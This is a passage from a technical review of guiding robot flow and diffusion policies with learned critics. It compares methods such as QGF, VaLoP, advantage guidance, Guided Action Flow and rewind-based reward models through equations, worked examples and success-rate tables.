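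Zhou and colleagues show a similar failure in a one-dimensional example with three clusters of actions. Naive guidance missed the best action at all three guidance weights they tried.

Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, gives the quantity whose gradient would be correct. The value of an unfinished action depends on the finished actions that can still follow from it:

V(aₜ) = β · log( average of exp(Q(s, a₁)/β) )

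The average is over those finished actions. At t = 1 there is only one, so V equals Q. Computing the average would take many samples at every step, so practical methods approximate it.

### From an unfinished action to a finished one

One approximation is to run the rest of the flow, score the finished action with the critic and differentiate that score with respect to the intermediate action aₜ. This requires backpropagation through time, in which the gradient passes backwards through every remaining step. Each step multiplies the gradient by another matrix, so errors can grow or the signal can vanish. In one dimension, ten factors of 1.5 enlarge a gradient about 58 times, and ten factors of 0.5 shrink it to about a thousandth.

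QGF replaces the remaining steps with a single large one:

â₁ = aₜ + (1 − t) · v(s, aₜ, t)

Because the velocity network v learns average directions, â₁ is ideally the average of the finished actions that can still follow. The chain rule now gives

gradient with respect to aₜ = Jᵀ ∇Q(s, â₁), where J = I + (1 − t) · ∂v/∂aₜ

The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which the numbers in â₁ change with the numbers in aₜ. QGF replaces J with the identity matrix I, which leaves only the critic's gradient, ∇Q(s, â₁), and avoids differentiating through the policy.

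To produce an action with M steps, each of length δ = 1/M:

1. Draw random noise a and set the clock t to 0.
2. Compute the velocity v(s, a, t) and the estimate â₁ = a + (1 − t)v.
3. Compute the critic's gradient g = ∇Q(s, â₁).
4. Replace a by a + δ(v + g/β) and advance the clock by δ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the clock reaches 1, and execute a.

In the example with the commands 2 and 4, suppose sampling takes ten steps and the guidance weight 1/β is 2. At t = 0.5, an unfinished action at 1.4 came from the command 2 with probability 60% and from the command 4 with probability 40%, so the estimate â₁ is 2.8 and the velocity is (2.8 − 1.4)/0.5 = 2.8. The critic's gradient at 2.8 is −1.6, so the new action is 1.4 + 0.1 × (2.8 − 2 × 1.6) = 1.36. The table compares this step with the alternatives and shows where each method ends if it continues in the same way.

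| Guidance | Gradient at t = 0.5 | Action at t = 0.6 | Finished action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.68 | 2.0 |
| Naive gradient | +1.2 | 1.92 | 3.6 |
| QGF | −1.6 | 1.36 | 2.0 |

At t = 0.6 the dividing line is at 1.8, and only the naive gradient has pushed the action across it.

The estimate â₁ can also be off-support. At t = 0 it is the average of all the commands recorded in that state. Here that average is 3, a command nobody gave. This matters less with ten nearly identical demonstrations, because their average lies close to all of them.

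### Dropping the Jacobian

Zhou and colleagues found that setting J to the identity improved results. They changed aₜ slightly at random and compared each kind of gradient before and after the change. The direction of QGF's gradient changed least. Including the Jacobian and running the full flow to find the finished action each made the gradient more sensitive.

The example shows why the full flow is so sensitive to small changes. From 1.4 it ends at 2, where the critic's gradient is 0, but from 1.6 it ends at 4, where the gradient is −4. The one-step estimates give gradients of −1.6 and −2.4, which change more gradually and already reflect the nearby worse command at 1.4.

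Kim proves that for an ideal flow policy, the Jacobian J equals t/(1 − t)² times the covariance of the finished actions that can still follow from aₜ. (Kim writes the formula with time reversed.) In the example at t = 0.8, J is 20 on the dividing line and almost 0 at the centre of either cluster. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that kept the Jacobian's rotation but removed its scaling, and it performed about as well as QGF. The formula predicts this result, because a covariance matrix has no rotation and removing its scaling leaves the identity.

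The covariance also protects against a bad critic when there are few demonstrations. If every demonstration has the action 0.5 in some state, an ideal cloned policy produces only 0.5 there. The covariance and J are 0, so the critic has no influence. This agrees with the tilted target, which only reweights actions the policy already produces.

QGF gives up this protection. At every step the policy's velocity leads back towards 0.5 and cancels the earlier guidance, but nothing cancels the guidance in the last step. The finished action is

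0.5 + (δ/β) · ∇Q(s, 0.5)

This equals a single gradient step on the finished action, so the two linear critics that fitted the same demonstrations would again move the action by 0.5 in opposite directions. When the demonstrations show only one action, guiding a flow policy throughout sampling is therefore no safer than adjusting its finished action.

### Higher scores from worse actions

Zhou and colleagues compared the critic's scores for each method's finished actions on 20 simulated tasks. QGF's actions scored almost as high as those from best-of-N selection and higher than those from backpropagation or from the versions of QGF with a Jacobian or a full flow. Actions from the naive gradient scored highest.

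But of all the gradient methods, the naive gradient produced actions farthest from both the nearest action in the dataset and the action that best-of-N selection chose. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it had exploited the critic's errors on unfamiliar actions. Among the other gradients, higher critic scores roughly went with better performance. The critic's score was therefore a useful measure of progress only for methods whose actions stayed near the data.

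The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five tasks in each environment and ten random seeds. A simulated arm has to move three or four cubes, solve a button puzzle, or rearrange a scene with a drawer and other objects. All methods use the same kind of IQL critic and output chunks of five commands. Efficient diffusion policy (EDP) also uses the one-step estimate â₁. It is the strongest of the study's methods that train the policy with the critic.

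| Where the critic acts | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle | Scene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on the finished action | 18.5 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 20.9 | 11.8 |
| Naive gradient | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| Backpropagation through all steps | 60.7 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 |
| One-step estimate with Jacobian | 62.1 | 9.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 48.4 |
| QGF | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |
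| Training the policy (EDP) | 74.3 | 13.8 | 38.2 | 78.1 | 51.1 |

The naive gradient scores about nine points lower than QGF on average, but it still beats backpropagation and ties with QGF in the scene environment. Dropping the Jacobian helped in two environments and made little difference or slightly hurt performance in the other two.

Correcting only the finished action did far worse than any form of guidance during sampling. Tuning chose the smallest of three step sizes for this correction in every environment, which suggests that larger corrections hurt performance. Sun and Song had found the same ranking using distances between camera images.

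Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate critic to score unfinished actions, using the first critic's scores of the finished actions as targets. This avoids using a critic on actions outside the range of its training data, but the method averaged only 42.3%.

Each method's settings were tuned on two of the five tasks in each environment, and the averages include those two tasks. QGF's lead over EDP is therefore too small to show that guidance is better than training the policy. QGF's practical advantage is that engineers can change the guidance weight without retraining anything.

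### Guidance and selection together

Best-of-N selection is a stronger competitor to QGF than most of the methods in the table. On the same 20 tasks, QGF with a single sample beat best-of-4 selection from the cloned policy. Best-of-16 did about as well as single-sample QGF, or slightly better. Zhou and colleagues matched best-of-16 by drawing four actions with QGF and executing the one with the highest score.

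Combining QGF with selection worked best with guidance weights 3 to 12.5 times smaller than those chosen for QGF alone. Selection can provide some of the improvement that would otherwise require a larger gradient correction.

In *Diffusion-DICE*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already proposed guiding first and selecting afterwards. They were concerned that guidance can lead to the best action in the wrong cluster, such as the best rim grip when a handle grip would be better. Drawing a few guided actions makes it more likely that one falls in the right cluster. Guiding first also requires fewer candidates than selection alone, so the critic is less likely to overrate one. Diffusion-DICE learns its guidance term only from recorded actions, without taking a critic's gradient at generated ones. On standard simulated datasets, it did better than earlier methods that only guided or only selected.

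### Harder tasks and better critics

Zhou and colleagues also tested four kinds of gradient guidance on 25 tasks in which the robot has to reach a given goal, again with ten seeds. QGF was consistently the best in the harder environments, but the naive gradient performed best in the easiest environment, a puzzle with 4 × 5 buttons. That environment also had the smallest dataset, with 3 million transitions compared with 100 million or a billion in the others. Difficulty and dataset size changed together, so the result doesn't establish which of them explains why the naive gradient performed best there.

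QGF's success also depends on how the critic is trained. Across 20 tasks with four seeds, QGF was much more successful with a critic trained on actions sampled from a learned policy than with the IQL critic. The first critic averaged the scores of ten networks, whereas the IQL critic took the lower score of two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampled actions. It does show that a better critic can improve QGF without a change to the sampling method.

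### Less data for the critic or the policy

Zhou and colleagues directly tested the effect of the critic's data by training critics on 100%, 50% and 25% of each dataset while the cloned policy kept all of it. Performance fell on some tasks but not others. They then gave the critic all the data and the policy only part of it. QGF's performance stayed about the same even when the policy had only a quarter of the data.

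A misleading gradient remains a problem even with a better policy, while an accurate one can compensate for a weaker policy. The results suggest that limited data would degrade the critic before the policy. They don't show what happens with ten demonstrations, because even a quarter of the 100 million transitions is 25 million, with rewards and a wide variety of behaviour.

In most environments, raising the guidance weight greatly improved success up to a point, beyond which larger weights pushed actions outside the data and success fell. The best weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.12.

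### Guiding late or looking ahead

Guiding only near the end of sampling is one way to avoid the least reliable estimates. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CGPO, which runs the early steps of a diffusion policy without guidance. In the last few steps, the critic's gradient at the estimated finished action changes the direction of each step but not its typical length, which helps keep the action close to those the policy would normally produce.

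CGPO uses these guided actions as training targets for the policy, which later acts without guidance. Its critic learns from the robot's own practice, not a fixed dataset. After a million steps of practice on each of five simulated walking tasks, CGPO's best returns exceeded those of all nine competing methods. On a four-legged walker, removing guidance lowered performance substantially, and removing only the length constraint lowered it less. Ding and colleagues argue for waiting to apply guidance, but they did not measure its benefit by comparing late guidance with guidance throughout.

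Waiting also has a drawback, because late guidance can adjust an action within its cluster but can hardly move it to the other one. In the example, an action on its way to 4 has reached about 3.6 when the clock reads 0.9, and the dividing line is then at 2.7. For the mug, late guidance might improve a rim grip but would not replace it with a handle grip.

Kim's VaLoP instead keeps the early guidance and tries to make it more accurate. The one-step estimate is least reliable early in sampling, when many finished actions are still possible and the critic's score for the average of those actions can differ greatly from the average of their scores. VaLoP therefore takes a trial step that removes 40% of the remaining noise and estimates the finished action from there. It then takes the critic's gradient and uses the Jacobian of the trial step to carry that gradient back to the current action.

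Kim compared the methods on existing robot policies in simulation, with 50 runs per task. The critics learned from the unguided policy's runs, about 640 per task on RoboCasa, which included both successes and failures. VaLoP-Fast trains a small network for each task to predict VaLoP's guidance, so the critic isn't needed when the robot acts. The table gives success rates in percent and the time to produce one action chunk with the smaller policy. That policy has about 600 million parameters and controls the robot in the LIBERO tasks.

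| Method | LIBERO, 30 tasks | RoboCasa, 18 tasks | Milliseconds per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 61.4 | 44.6 | 448 |
| Best-of-N selection | 63.0 | 46.7 | 463 |
| QGF | 65.7 | 47.1 | 587 |
| One-step estimate with Jacobian | 65.3 | 45.7 | 1,045 |
| VaLoP | 66.3 | 47.4 | 2,048 |
| VaLoP-Fast | 67.0 | 47.4 | 460 |

All the methods improved on the policy alone, but the evidence that VaLoP beats QGF is weak. Kim chose each method's guidance strength using the same success rates that the table reports, and tested whether VaLoP's gains over the policy alone were statistically significant, but not its gains over QGF. Averaging the LIBERO success rates over all five strengths, instead of taking the best strength for each group of tasks, gives 63.8% for QGF, 64.3% for VaLoP and 64.1% for VaLoP-Fast.

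Dropping the Jacobian also had different effects in the two studies. In VaLoP, dropping the Jacobian of the trial step lowered success on all three groups of LIBERO tasks, by 2.4 to 4 points, though only one of these differences was statistically significant. For the single large step in QGF, dropping it did no harm in the same experiments. A shorter step has a Jacobian closer to the identity, which should amplify the gradient's errors less.

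Zhou and colleagues calculated that best-of-N selection needs orders of magnitude more arithmetic than QGF. But on the robot policy, choosing among eight candidates took less time than QGF, because the candidates can be computed in parallel, while QGF's gradient steps must run one after another.

### Guidance without differentiating the critic

In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) steer a flow policy without using the critic's gradient. They train the policy to produce actions of a requested quality, then steer it towards high quality by comparing two requests.

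Suppose each action has a label y, equal to its advantage A(s, a) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action under a requested label:

log π(a | s, y) = log μ(a | s) − (y − A(s, a))²/(2σ²) + a constant

Subtract this expression for a low label y₋ from the same expression for a high label y₊. The cloned policy μ and the terms in A² cancel:

log π(a | s, y₊) − log π(a | s, y₋) = A(s, a) · (y₊ − y₋)/σ² + a constant

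The gradient of the left side therefore points in the same direction as the gradient of the advantage, which equals ∇ₐQ because V(s) does not depend on the action. Adding the difference between the two requests to the cloned policy's direction gives the tilted target for finished actions but, as in QGF, is an approximation for unfinished ones.

Most recorded states contain only one action, so the network would have little chance to learn how good and bad actions differ. Zhou and Levine therefore draw seven more actions from the cloned policy in each state and score all eight with the critic. They standardise the advantages within each state, use them as labels, and train the network to produce each action given its label. When the robot acts, the method compares the network's outputs for the labels +1 and −1.

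The critic now only has to score actions that the policy might propose, so its gradient no longer matters directly, though its errors still do. If ten demonstrations make the cloned policy almost deterministic, the seven extra actions will be nearly identical. Standardising the critic's scores then enlarges tiny differences between them, and the network may learn from noise.

### Near-expert demonstrations

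The same paper contains the test closest to learning from a few demonstrations. Zhou and Levine used six simulated tasks from a benchmark whose data imitate the statistics of human demonstrations. The data come from near-expert policies and contain 10,000 or 30,000 transitions, 5 or 15 times as many as ten demonstrations of 200 steps. Zhou and Levine trained the critics using IQL with τ = 0.5, so the critics estimated the average value of the recorded behaviour. The table gives success rates in percent over ten seeds.

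| Tasks | Transitions | QGF | EDP | Advantage guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 10,000 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 95.9 |
| Two blocks | 30,000 | 50.2 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
| Chamber | 10,000 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 73.3 |

QGF averages 56% over all six tasks with demonstrations, and advantage guidance averages 83%. On 20 tasks with a million transitions of undirected play each, they average 59% and 67%. The gap is much wider on the demonstrations, at 27 points compared with 8. Zhou and Levine expected demonstrations to be harder for reinforcement learning because their narrow coverage makes extrapolation errors harder to avoid.

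Despite QGF's low scores, guidance by the critic's gradient probably improved on cloning. The search for a guidance weight included 0, which is plain cloning, yet it selected 0.32, the largest weight tried, for five of the six tasks. A still larger weight might have helped more. With two blocks, EDP trained the policy with the gradient of the same kind of critic and succeeded 84% of the time, so the critic's gradient contained useful information that QGF did not extract.

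Best-of-N selection did not solve the problem either. With enough candidates, it slightly outperformed advantage guidance on the play data, but advantage guidance was clearly better on the demonstrations, even when N was large. Training lengths favoured advantage guidance on the one-block task. It trained for 100,000 steps and the other methods trained for a million, which gave them more opportunity to overfit a small dataset. This cannot explain its lead on the other five tasks, where the training lengths were equal.

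These datasets also include a small fraction of failed demonstrations. A critic trained on ten successful recordings would have no such examples, and neither gradient guidance nor advantage guidance can supply them.

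## Training the critic on the proposal policy's own attempts

A critic trained on ten successful recordings has no data on what happens after the gripper drifts, or when another policy grips the mug by its rim. To fill this gap directly, engineers clone a policy from the demonstrations, freeze it, run it on the robot, and train the critic on those runs, including the failures. The critic's data then cover the states this policy reaches and the actions it proposes there.

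Such runs also contain evidence about the critic's slope. When every demonstration took the action 0.5, critics with slopes of +2 and −2 fitted equally well. A flow policy starts from fresh noise each time, so it might take 0.4 in one run and 0.6 in another. If the runs with 0.6 succeed more often, a critic with a negative slope no longer fits. The runs also show how well this policy, rather than the expert, does from each state.

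### Forty demonstrations and forty attempts

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Action Flow*, tested this on a real robot arm with six tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle in a box. Their policy was SmolVLA, a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. It has about 450 million parameters and generates actions with a flow. For each task they did the following:

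1. They fine-tuned the policy on 40 human demonstrations, checked it on 10 more, and froze it.
2. They ran the frozen policy 40 times and recorded whether each run succeeded.
3. They trained a small critic on these runs with IQL, holding some runs back for validation. The reward was 1 for the last chunk of a successful run and 0 for every other chunk.
4. At each of the policy's ten sampling steps, they took the critic's gradient at a one-step estimate of the finished action, as in QGF. They shortened the gradient to a length of at most 1 and added half of it to the policy's velocity.

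Forty runs of 30 seconds would give about 360 training examples, which is very little data for a critic with 2.7 million parameters. Each example covers a chunk of 50 commands, which takes more than three seconds at 15 commands per second, so each run would give only about nine examples.

The table gives success rates in percent over 40 runs per task. The last column is from a control experiment on three of the tasks, in which random directions replaced the critic's gradient.

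| Task | Policy alone | Critic's gradient | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a box | 70.0 | 85.0 | 65.0 |
| Mug onto a box | 50.0 | 67.5 | – |
| Stapler into a box | 55.0 | 77.5 | – |
| Sorting parcels | 57.5 | 92.5 | 40.0 |
| Screwdriver into a box | 60.0 | 80.0 | – |
| Stacking boxes | 67.5 | 92.5 | 50.0 |

Guidance raised success over all six tasks from 60.0% to 82.5%. Yang and colleagues then changed the lighting or added a distracting object in the bottle, mug and stapler tasks, with 20 runs per condition. With these changes, the policy alone succeeded 34.2% of the time and the guided policy 49.2%. This gain of 15.0 points is close to the 18.3 points that guidance added on the same three tasks under normal conditions. But the guided policy still succeeded less often than the unguided policy had before the changes (58.3%).

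Yang and colleagues compared guidance with the frozen policy but not with a retrained one, so their comparison doesn't show whether a critic is the best use of 40 extra runs. A team could instead retrain the policy on the successful runs. When Sun and Song did this in simulation, it improved on plain cloning in all five of their settings.

### A random direction of the same size

Guidance might help for reasons unrelated to the critic's knowledge. Any small disturbance could, for example, free a gripper that has got stuck. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues kept the size of each correction and randomised its direction. At every sampling step they computed the critic's gradient g, drew a vector u of random numbers with one entry for each of the 400 numbers in the chunk, and used

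g_random = (‖g‖ / ‖u‖) · u

in place of g. The limit on length, the weight of one half and the schedule stayed the same.

Across the three tasks in the control, the critic's direction raised success from 65.0% to 90.0%, while random directions lowered it to 51.7%. With 120 runs per method, the 38-point gap between them is strong evidence that the critic's gradient pointed in a useful direction. The earlier comparisons of guidance methods all isolate the effect of direction less well, because changing the method usually changed the size of the correction too.

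The harm from random directions is less certain. If the runs are independent, the drop of 13.3 points has a margin of error of about 12 points. The control also did not exactly match the critic's total movement, because each of its ten steps used a new random direction. Those steps partly cancelled, while the critic's could add up.

### What the critic needs to observe

The critic took in the camera features, the arm's joint positions and the proposed chunk. Yang and colleagues also trained one critic without the camera features and another without the joint positions, and tested them on the bottle and stacking tasks. The full critic raised success by 20.0 points. The critic without camera features lowered it by 21.3 points and the one without joint positions by 17.5, although the policy still received all its usual inputs.

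A critic with missing inputs can have a consistently wrong slope. If the hook is to the right of the gripper in most successful runs and to the left in the others, a critic that can't locate the hook learns that moving right tends to lead to success, so it pushes the gripper right even when the hook is on the left. The policy can locate the hook, but the critic pushes its next chunk to the right too. Pushing in random directions lowered success by about 11 points on these two tasks, so the incomplete critics may have been worse than random, though 80 runs per method are too few to be sure.

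Yang and colleagues also checked the full critic's scores on 40 bottle runs that it had not trained on. They divided each run into stages and calculated, for each stage, the chance that a random successful run outscored a random failed one. It was 66% in the first stage and 99.7% in the last. By the last stage, the camera may show whether the bottle is in the box, so a critic could reach 99.7% by scoring the scene and ignoring the action. Such a critic would have no action gradient. The first-stage figure, from the part of the run when a correction can still change the outcome, is much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

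A further test showed that the critic responded to the action. Yang and colleagues held the camera image fixed and replaced the chunk with one from a similar stage of another run. The score changed by about nine times the range of scores among four of the policy's own proposals. Shuffling the commands within the chunk changed the score by 0.6 times that range. These figures measure only the size of the change, so the random-direction control remains the better evidence that the score changed in the right direction.

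### How far the corrections moved the action

The corrections were very small. Yang and colleagues generated pairs of chunks from the same noise, one with guidance and one without, and measured the distance between the two. They divided it by the typical distance between two chunks that the frozen policy generates from different noise. The ratio was 2.7% for the bottle task, 4.5% for parcels and 2.8% for stacking.

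In the bottle task, a typical number in the chunk changed by about 0.001 in the policy's normalised units. With the limit on the gradient's length, the ten pushes could have changed it by up to about 0.025 if they had all pointed the same way and the policy's velocity had not changed in response. So either the gradient was usually far shorter than its limit, or the policy's velocity cancelled most of the push, as happens when a cloned policy puts most of its probability on one action.

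The correction seems too small to raise the success rate from 65% to 90%, since drawing new noise moves the chunk more than twenty times as far. One possible reason is that only a few of a chunk's 400 numbers may matter at a given moment. If two of the policy's chunks are a distance of 1 apart, and the difference is spread evenly over all the numbers, each number differs by 0.05. A correction of length 0.03 that falls on a single number changes it by 60% of that difference, while one in a random direction changes each number by about 3% of it. The critic also corrects every chunk, so a slight but consistent bias can build up over a run. This explanation makes it harder to understand why random directions did harm, unless the harm came from chance or from jitter between successive commands.

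A chunk that moves by 3% to 5% of the policy's spread is still close to what the policy might have produced unaided. The critic learned from that policy's actions, so the experiment tested its gradient almost entirely within the support of its training data. The changed lighting and added objects moved the camera images outside that data, but not the actions. The results are therefore good evidence for local corrections to a policy the critic has data on, but almost none for large corrections or for proposals from a policy whose runs the critic never trained on.

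Work on other policies shows that the size of the correction matters a great deal. *TraceFlow* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) guides a frozen policy without a critic. It looks up recorded actions from similar moments, then pulls the policy's action towards those from successful runs and away from those from failed runs. On eight simulated tasks, the policy alone succeeded 56.75% of the time. With no limit on the pull, success fell to 24.25%. With the pull limited to a fifth of the policy's own velocity, success was 57.75%, only one percentage point higher than without guidance.

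The same method did much better on a real robot that had to pack three fruits in a fixed order. The policy alone succeeded in 21 of 50 runs, and the guided policy in 39. After Zhang, Liu and colleagues added the robot's own successes and failures to the store of recordings, the robot succeeded in 47. But across a benchmark of 26 simulated tasks, guidance left the average success rate unchanged at about 35%.

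Kim and colleagues, who also trained their critics on a frozen policy's runs, tested whether a guidance strength chosen in simulation works on a real arm. They treat *Guided Action Flow* as a variant of QGF because the two share an update rule. At the strength that had worked best in simulation, this rule barely changed the success rate on the real arm, which was 66.7% over 75 runs without guidance and 68.0% with it.

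Their own method trains a separate network to predict the guidance. The targets are the critic's gradients at finished actions, carried back through the remaining sampling steps. With its own guidance strength taken from simulation, the method reached 84.0% on the same 75 starting positions. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in simulation, so the difference on the robot may come from how well each guidance strength transferred rather than from a better guidance direction.

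A similar problem appeared in simulation, where Kim and colleagues chose QGF's strength on nine tasks of a group and applied it to the tenth, repeating this for every task. In two of four groups, average success was slightly lower than with the unguided policy, falling from 71.6% to 69.6% and from 33.6% to 31.8%. Yang and colleagues used one strength for all their real tasks and improved on each of them, but the same value may not work with a different robot or critic.

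### Guiding later versions of the policy

As soon as a policy improves, a critic trained on its earlier runs has data covering less of what the policy does. Wang, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PPGuide* with diffusion policies on eight simulated tasks. They trained each policy on a tenth of the usual expert demonstrations and saved copies during training. They collected runs from the copies saved after 250 to 450 passes through the data and used those runs to guide later copies.

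Their critic is a classifier of short stretches of behaviour. Since the only label is whether a whole run succeeded, they first have to find the moments that mattered:

1. A network receives all the stretches of a run, gives each a weight, and predicts success or failure from the weighted average. Training teaches it to put large weights on revealing stretches.
2. Stretches with unusually large weights get the label "relevant to success" or "relevant to failure", depending on how the run ended. All others, more than ten times as many, count as irrelevant.
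3. A second, smaller network learns to predict these labels from the observation and the action.
4. On every other denoising step, its gradient moves the action towards the success label and, more strongly, away from the failure label.

Wang, Jha and colleagues chose a weak attraction to success because a movement that is right for the final grasp may be wrong at any other time.

For copies saved after 500 and 550 passes, average success rose from 48.0% to 53.3%. Success improved in 14 of 16 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell by two percentage points in the other. These results use the best settings from a search, which favours the guided policy.

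They also used the classifiers for two tasks to guide copies of the policy trained for 1,300 to 1,600 passes. The changes ranged from −4 to +18 points and averaged +7.5, so the guidance did not depend on the exact policy that had supplied the runs. But these later copies had the same design and demonstrations, so they probably made similar mistakes. A policy trained on other operators' data would be a harder test.

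The method needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. If a policy cloned from ten mug recordings dropped the mug in every run, the first network could not learn which moments lead to success. Wang, Jha and colleagues also warn that the network may pick out a feature that just happens to recur in successful runs.

### Training the slope directly

All these methods train the critic to fit scores or labels, and its gradient is a by-product. Some researchers have instead made the gradient a training target. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) introduced a function G(s, a) that represents the slope of the value with respect to the action. For a small change ε to the action, the predicted change in value is the inner product of G and ε. If G is 2 and ε is 0.01, the predicted change is 0.02. Learning G requires data on what happens when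 the action changes slightly.

MAGE, the method of D'Oro and Jaśkowski, gets its slope targets from a learned dynamics model instead, and takes roughly twice as long to train as a similar method that fits only values. It also needs the slope of the reward. They supplied the exact reward function in most of their experiments, but a learned one worked nearly as well on standard simulated tasks. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) extends their argument to random outcomes by matching the whole distribution of action gradients.

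Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevVLA*, take slope targets from preferred actions, with no dynamics model. Their critic is an energy function, which gives better actions lower values. The energy of an action z in a situation c is

E(c, z) = ½ zᵀQ(c)z − b(c)ᵀz − R(c, z)

where Q(c) is a matrix with only positive eigenvalues (not the critic Q(s, a)), b(c) is a vector, and R is a small neural network. The first two terms form a bowl with a single lowest point. With one action number, Q = 4 and b = 2, the bottom is at 0.5, and the downhill direction is 2 − 4z. That is −1.2 at z = 0.8 and +0.8 at z = 0.3, so both actions move towards 0.5. The linear critics lacked such a shape, although here too the network R can distort it.

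To train the slope, Wang, Zhang and colleagues take a preferred action μ, add noise of size σ to get ã, and require the downhill direction at ã to match

(μ − ã)/σ²

If μ is 0.5, σ is 0.1 and ã is 0.6, the target is −10, which points back to 0.5. The preferred action may be an expert's, or the policy's own action moved partway towards the expert's. Like the negative examples in VINS, the noise adds an assumption about the slope but no new observation. The gradient leads towards the preferred action, so following it raises the chance of success only if the preference was right.

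They trained a separate energy function for each of five simulated benchmarks and kept the original policies frozen. Depending on the benchmark, they used the energy to rank proposals or its gradient to correct actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Source of the preferences | Use | Policy alone | With JevVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | Outcomes and a scripted expert's corrections | Gradient | 75.84 | 77.12 |
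| LanguageTable | Scripted expert | Gradient | 78.00 | 79.60 |
| VIMA | Outcomes and closeness to an expert | Ranking | 84.77 | 87.08 |
| LIBERO Plus | Closeness to demonstrations | Ranking | 78.63 | 80.15 |
| CLIPort | Outcomes | Ranking | 34.22 | 35.50 |

The gains range from 1.28 to 2.31 points, far smaller than those on Yang and colleagues' robot, and are very uneven. On MetaWorld, the success rate rose from 28% to 70% on the basketball task but fell from 100% to 84% on opening a tap. On LanguageTable, only four more runs out of 250 succeeded. In both benchmarks with gradient corrections, a scripted expert could supply the right action in states the policy had reached, which ten old recordings can't do.

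Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a critic can rank the recorded actions correctly and still have unreliable gradients between them. Their experiments don't measure how often this happens, because no benchmark uses the same trained energy both to rank actions and to supply gradients. Kim and colleagues used the same critics for both and found the reverse problem. Ranking with those critics made the policy fail almost every time, while small gradient corrections raised its success rate from 75.0% to 76.1%.

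On CLIPort, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the preferences were responsible for the gain. In 1,032 situations, they ran each of five candidate actions to the end of the task, and they trained the energy on the outcomes. Over 1,800 test runs, the policy alone succeeded 34.22% of the time, and ranking its actions with the trained energy raised this to 35.50%. Success was slightly lower than with the policy alone when they shuffled the preference labels (33.61%) or left the energy untrained (33.67%), so the energy did not help without correct labels. Compared with the policy alone, the trained energy turned 82 failures into successes and 59 successes into failures.

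These comparisons show that the labels must belong to the right actions, but not which kind of label is best. No experiment compared energies trained on outcomes, corrections and closeness to demonstrations on the same task. The gain on LIBERO Plus, where closeness to demonstrations was the only supervision, was about as large as the gain from outcomes on CLIPort, but the two benchmarks also differ in their policies, tasks and number of candidates. The shuffling tests covered only ranking, and nobody repeated them on MetaWorld or LanguageTable, where the improvement came from the gradient.

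## Supplying the missing failures

Running a policy on the robot produces real failures, but someone has to reset the scene after each run, and some failures break things. Several teams have instead tried to make failures out of recordings of successful runs. Most of this work concerns reward models, which are critics that score how well a robot is doing a task, given a video of the robot and a written instruction. These models usually cover many tasks and robots, so they are trained on far more than ten recordings, although some need only a few from the robot they will score.

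### Progress and elapsed time

The usual training label is progress, which is t/T for frame t of a successful recording with T frames. This is the expert's value, rescaled. With a reward of −1 per step, the value at frame t is −(T − t), and dividing by T and adding 1 gives t/T. A progress model therefore lacks training labels outside the recorded states, as does any critic learned only from the expert's recordings.

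A model can also fit progress labels just by counting frames, because progress rises steadily with time in a successful run. Suppose every mug recording has 200 frames, and in a new run the gripper drops the mug at frame 100 but continues towards the hook. A model that counts frames gives frame 150 a score of 0.75, the same as in a successful run. A model that scores the gripper's distance from the hook makes the same mistake.

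Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, tried to block the shortcut by marking only the first frame's position in the video. When they marked every frame's position, the rank correlation between scores and progress in successful videos of new tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But the model became worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, where the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Checking whether scores rise during successful videos is a common test of reward models, and here it favoured the model that was worse at ranking attempts.

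### Playing a success backwards

ReWiND makes failures by rewinding. It picks a random frame i of a successful video, discards everything after it, and appends the k frames before it in reverse order. If the gripper has just grasped the mug at frame i, the reversed part looks like the gripper letting go. With frames o, instruction z and score R, the loss is

Σₜ₌₁…ᵢ ( R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T )² + Σₜ₌₁…ₖ ( R(o₁…oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁…oᵢ₋ₜ, z) − (i − t)/T )²

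With T = 200, i = 150 and k = 50, the label rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.50. The edited video also has 200 frames, so a model that counted frames would wrongly give its last frame a score of 1. Another term trains the score towards 0 when the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction.

The model learned from five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot demonstrations. Zhang, Luo and colleagues then tested it on 17 new tasks, with two failed, two nearly successful and two successful attempts at each. Without rewinding, the rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. The 100 simulated demonstrations, which came from the same setting as the tests, mattered more for ranking than the public recordings. Removing the simulated demonstrations lowered the correlation to 0.18, while removing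 the public recordings lowered it to 0.76.

On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND's rewards raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With a competing reward model, success rose only from 8% to 10%. A person also told the robot when it had succeeded, but in simulation, practice with a success signal alone left the success rate close to zero.

### Changing the instruction or the ending

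Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, leave the order of the frames alone. Their model gives a whole run a score from 1, for no success, to 5, for perfect completion. They make low-scoring examples in two ways:

- *Wrong instructions.* A vision-language model, which processes images and text, describes a successful video. Language models then write instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure to clean the pot.
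- *Early endings.* They keep the instruction but cut the video short, so the task remains unfinished.

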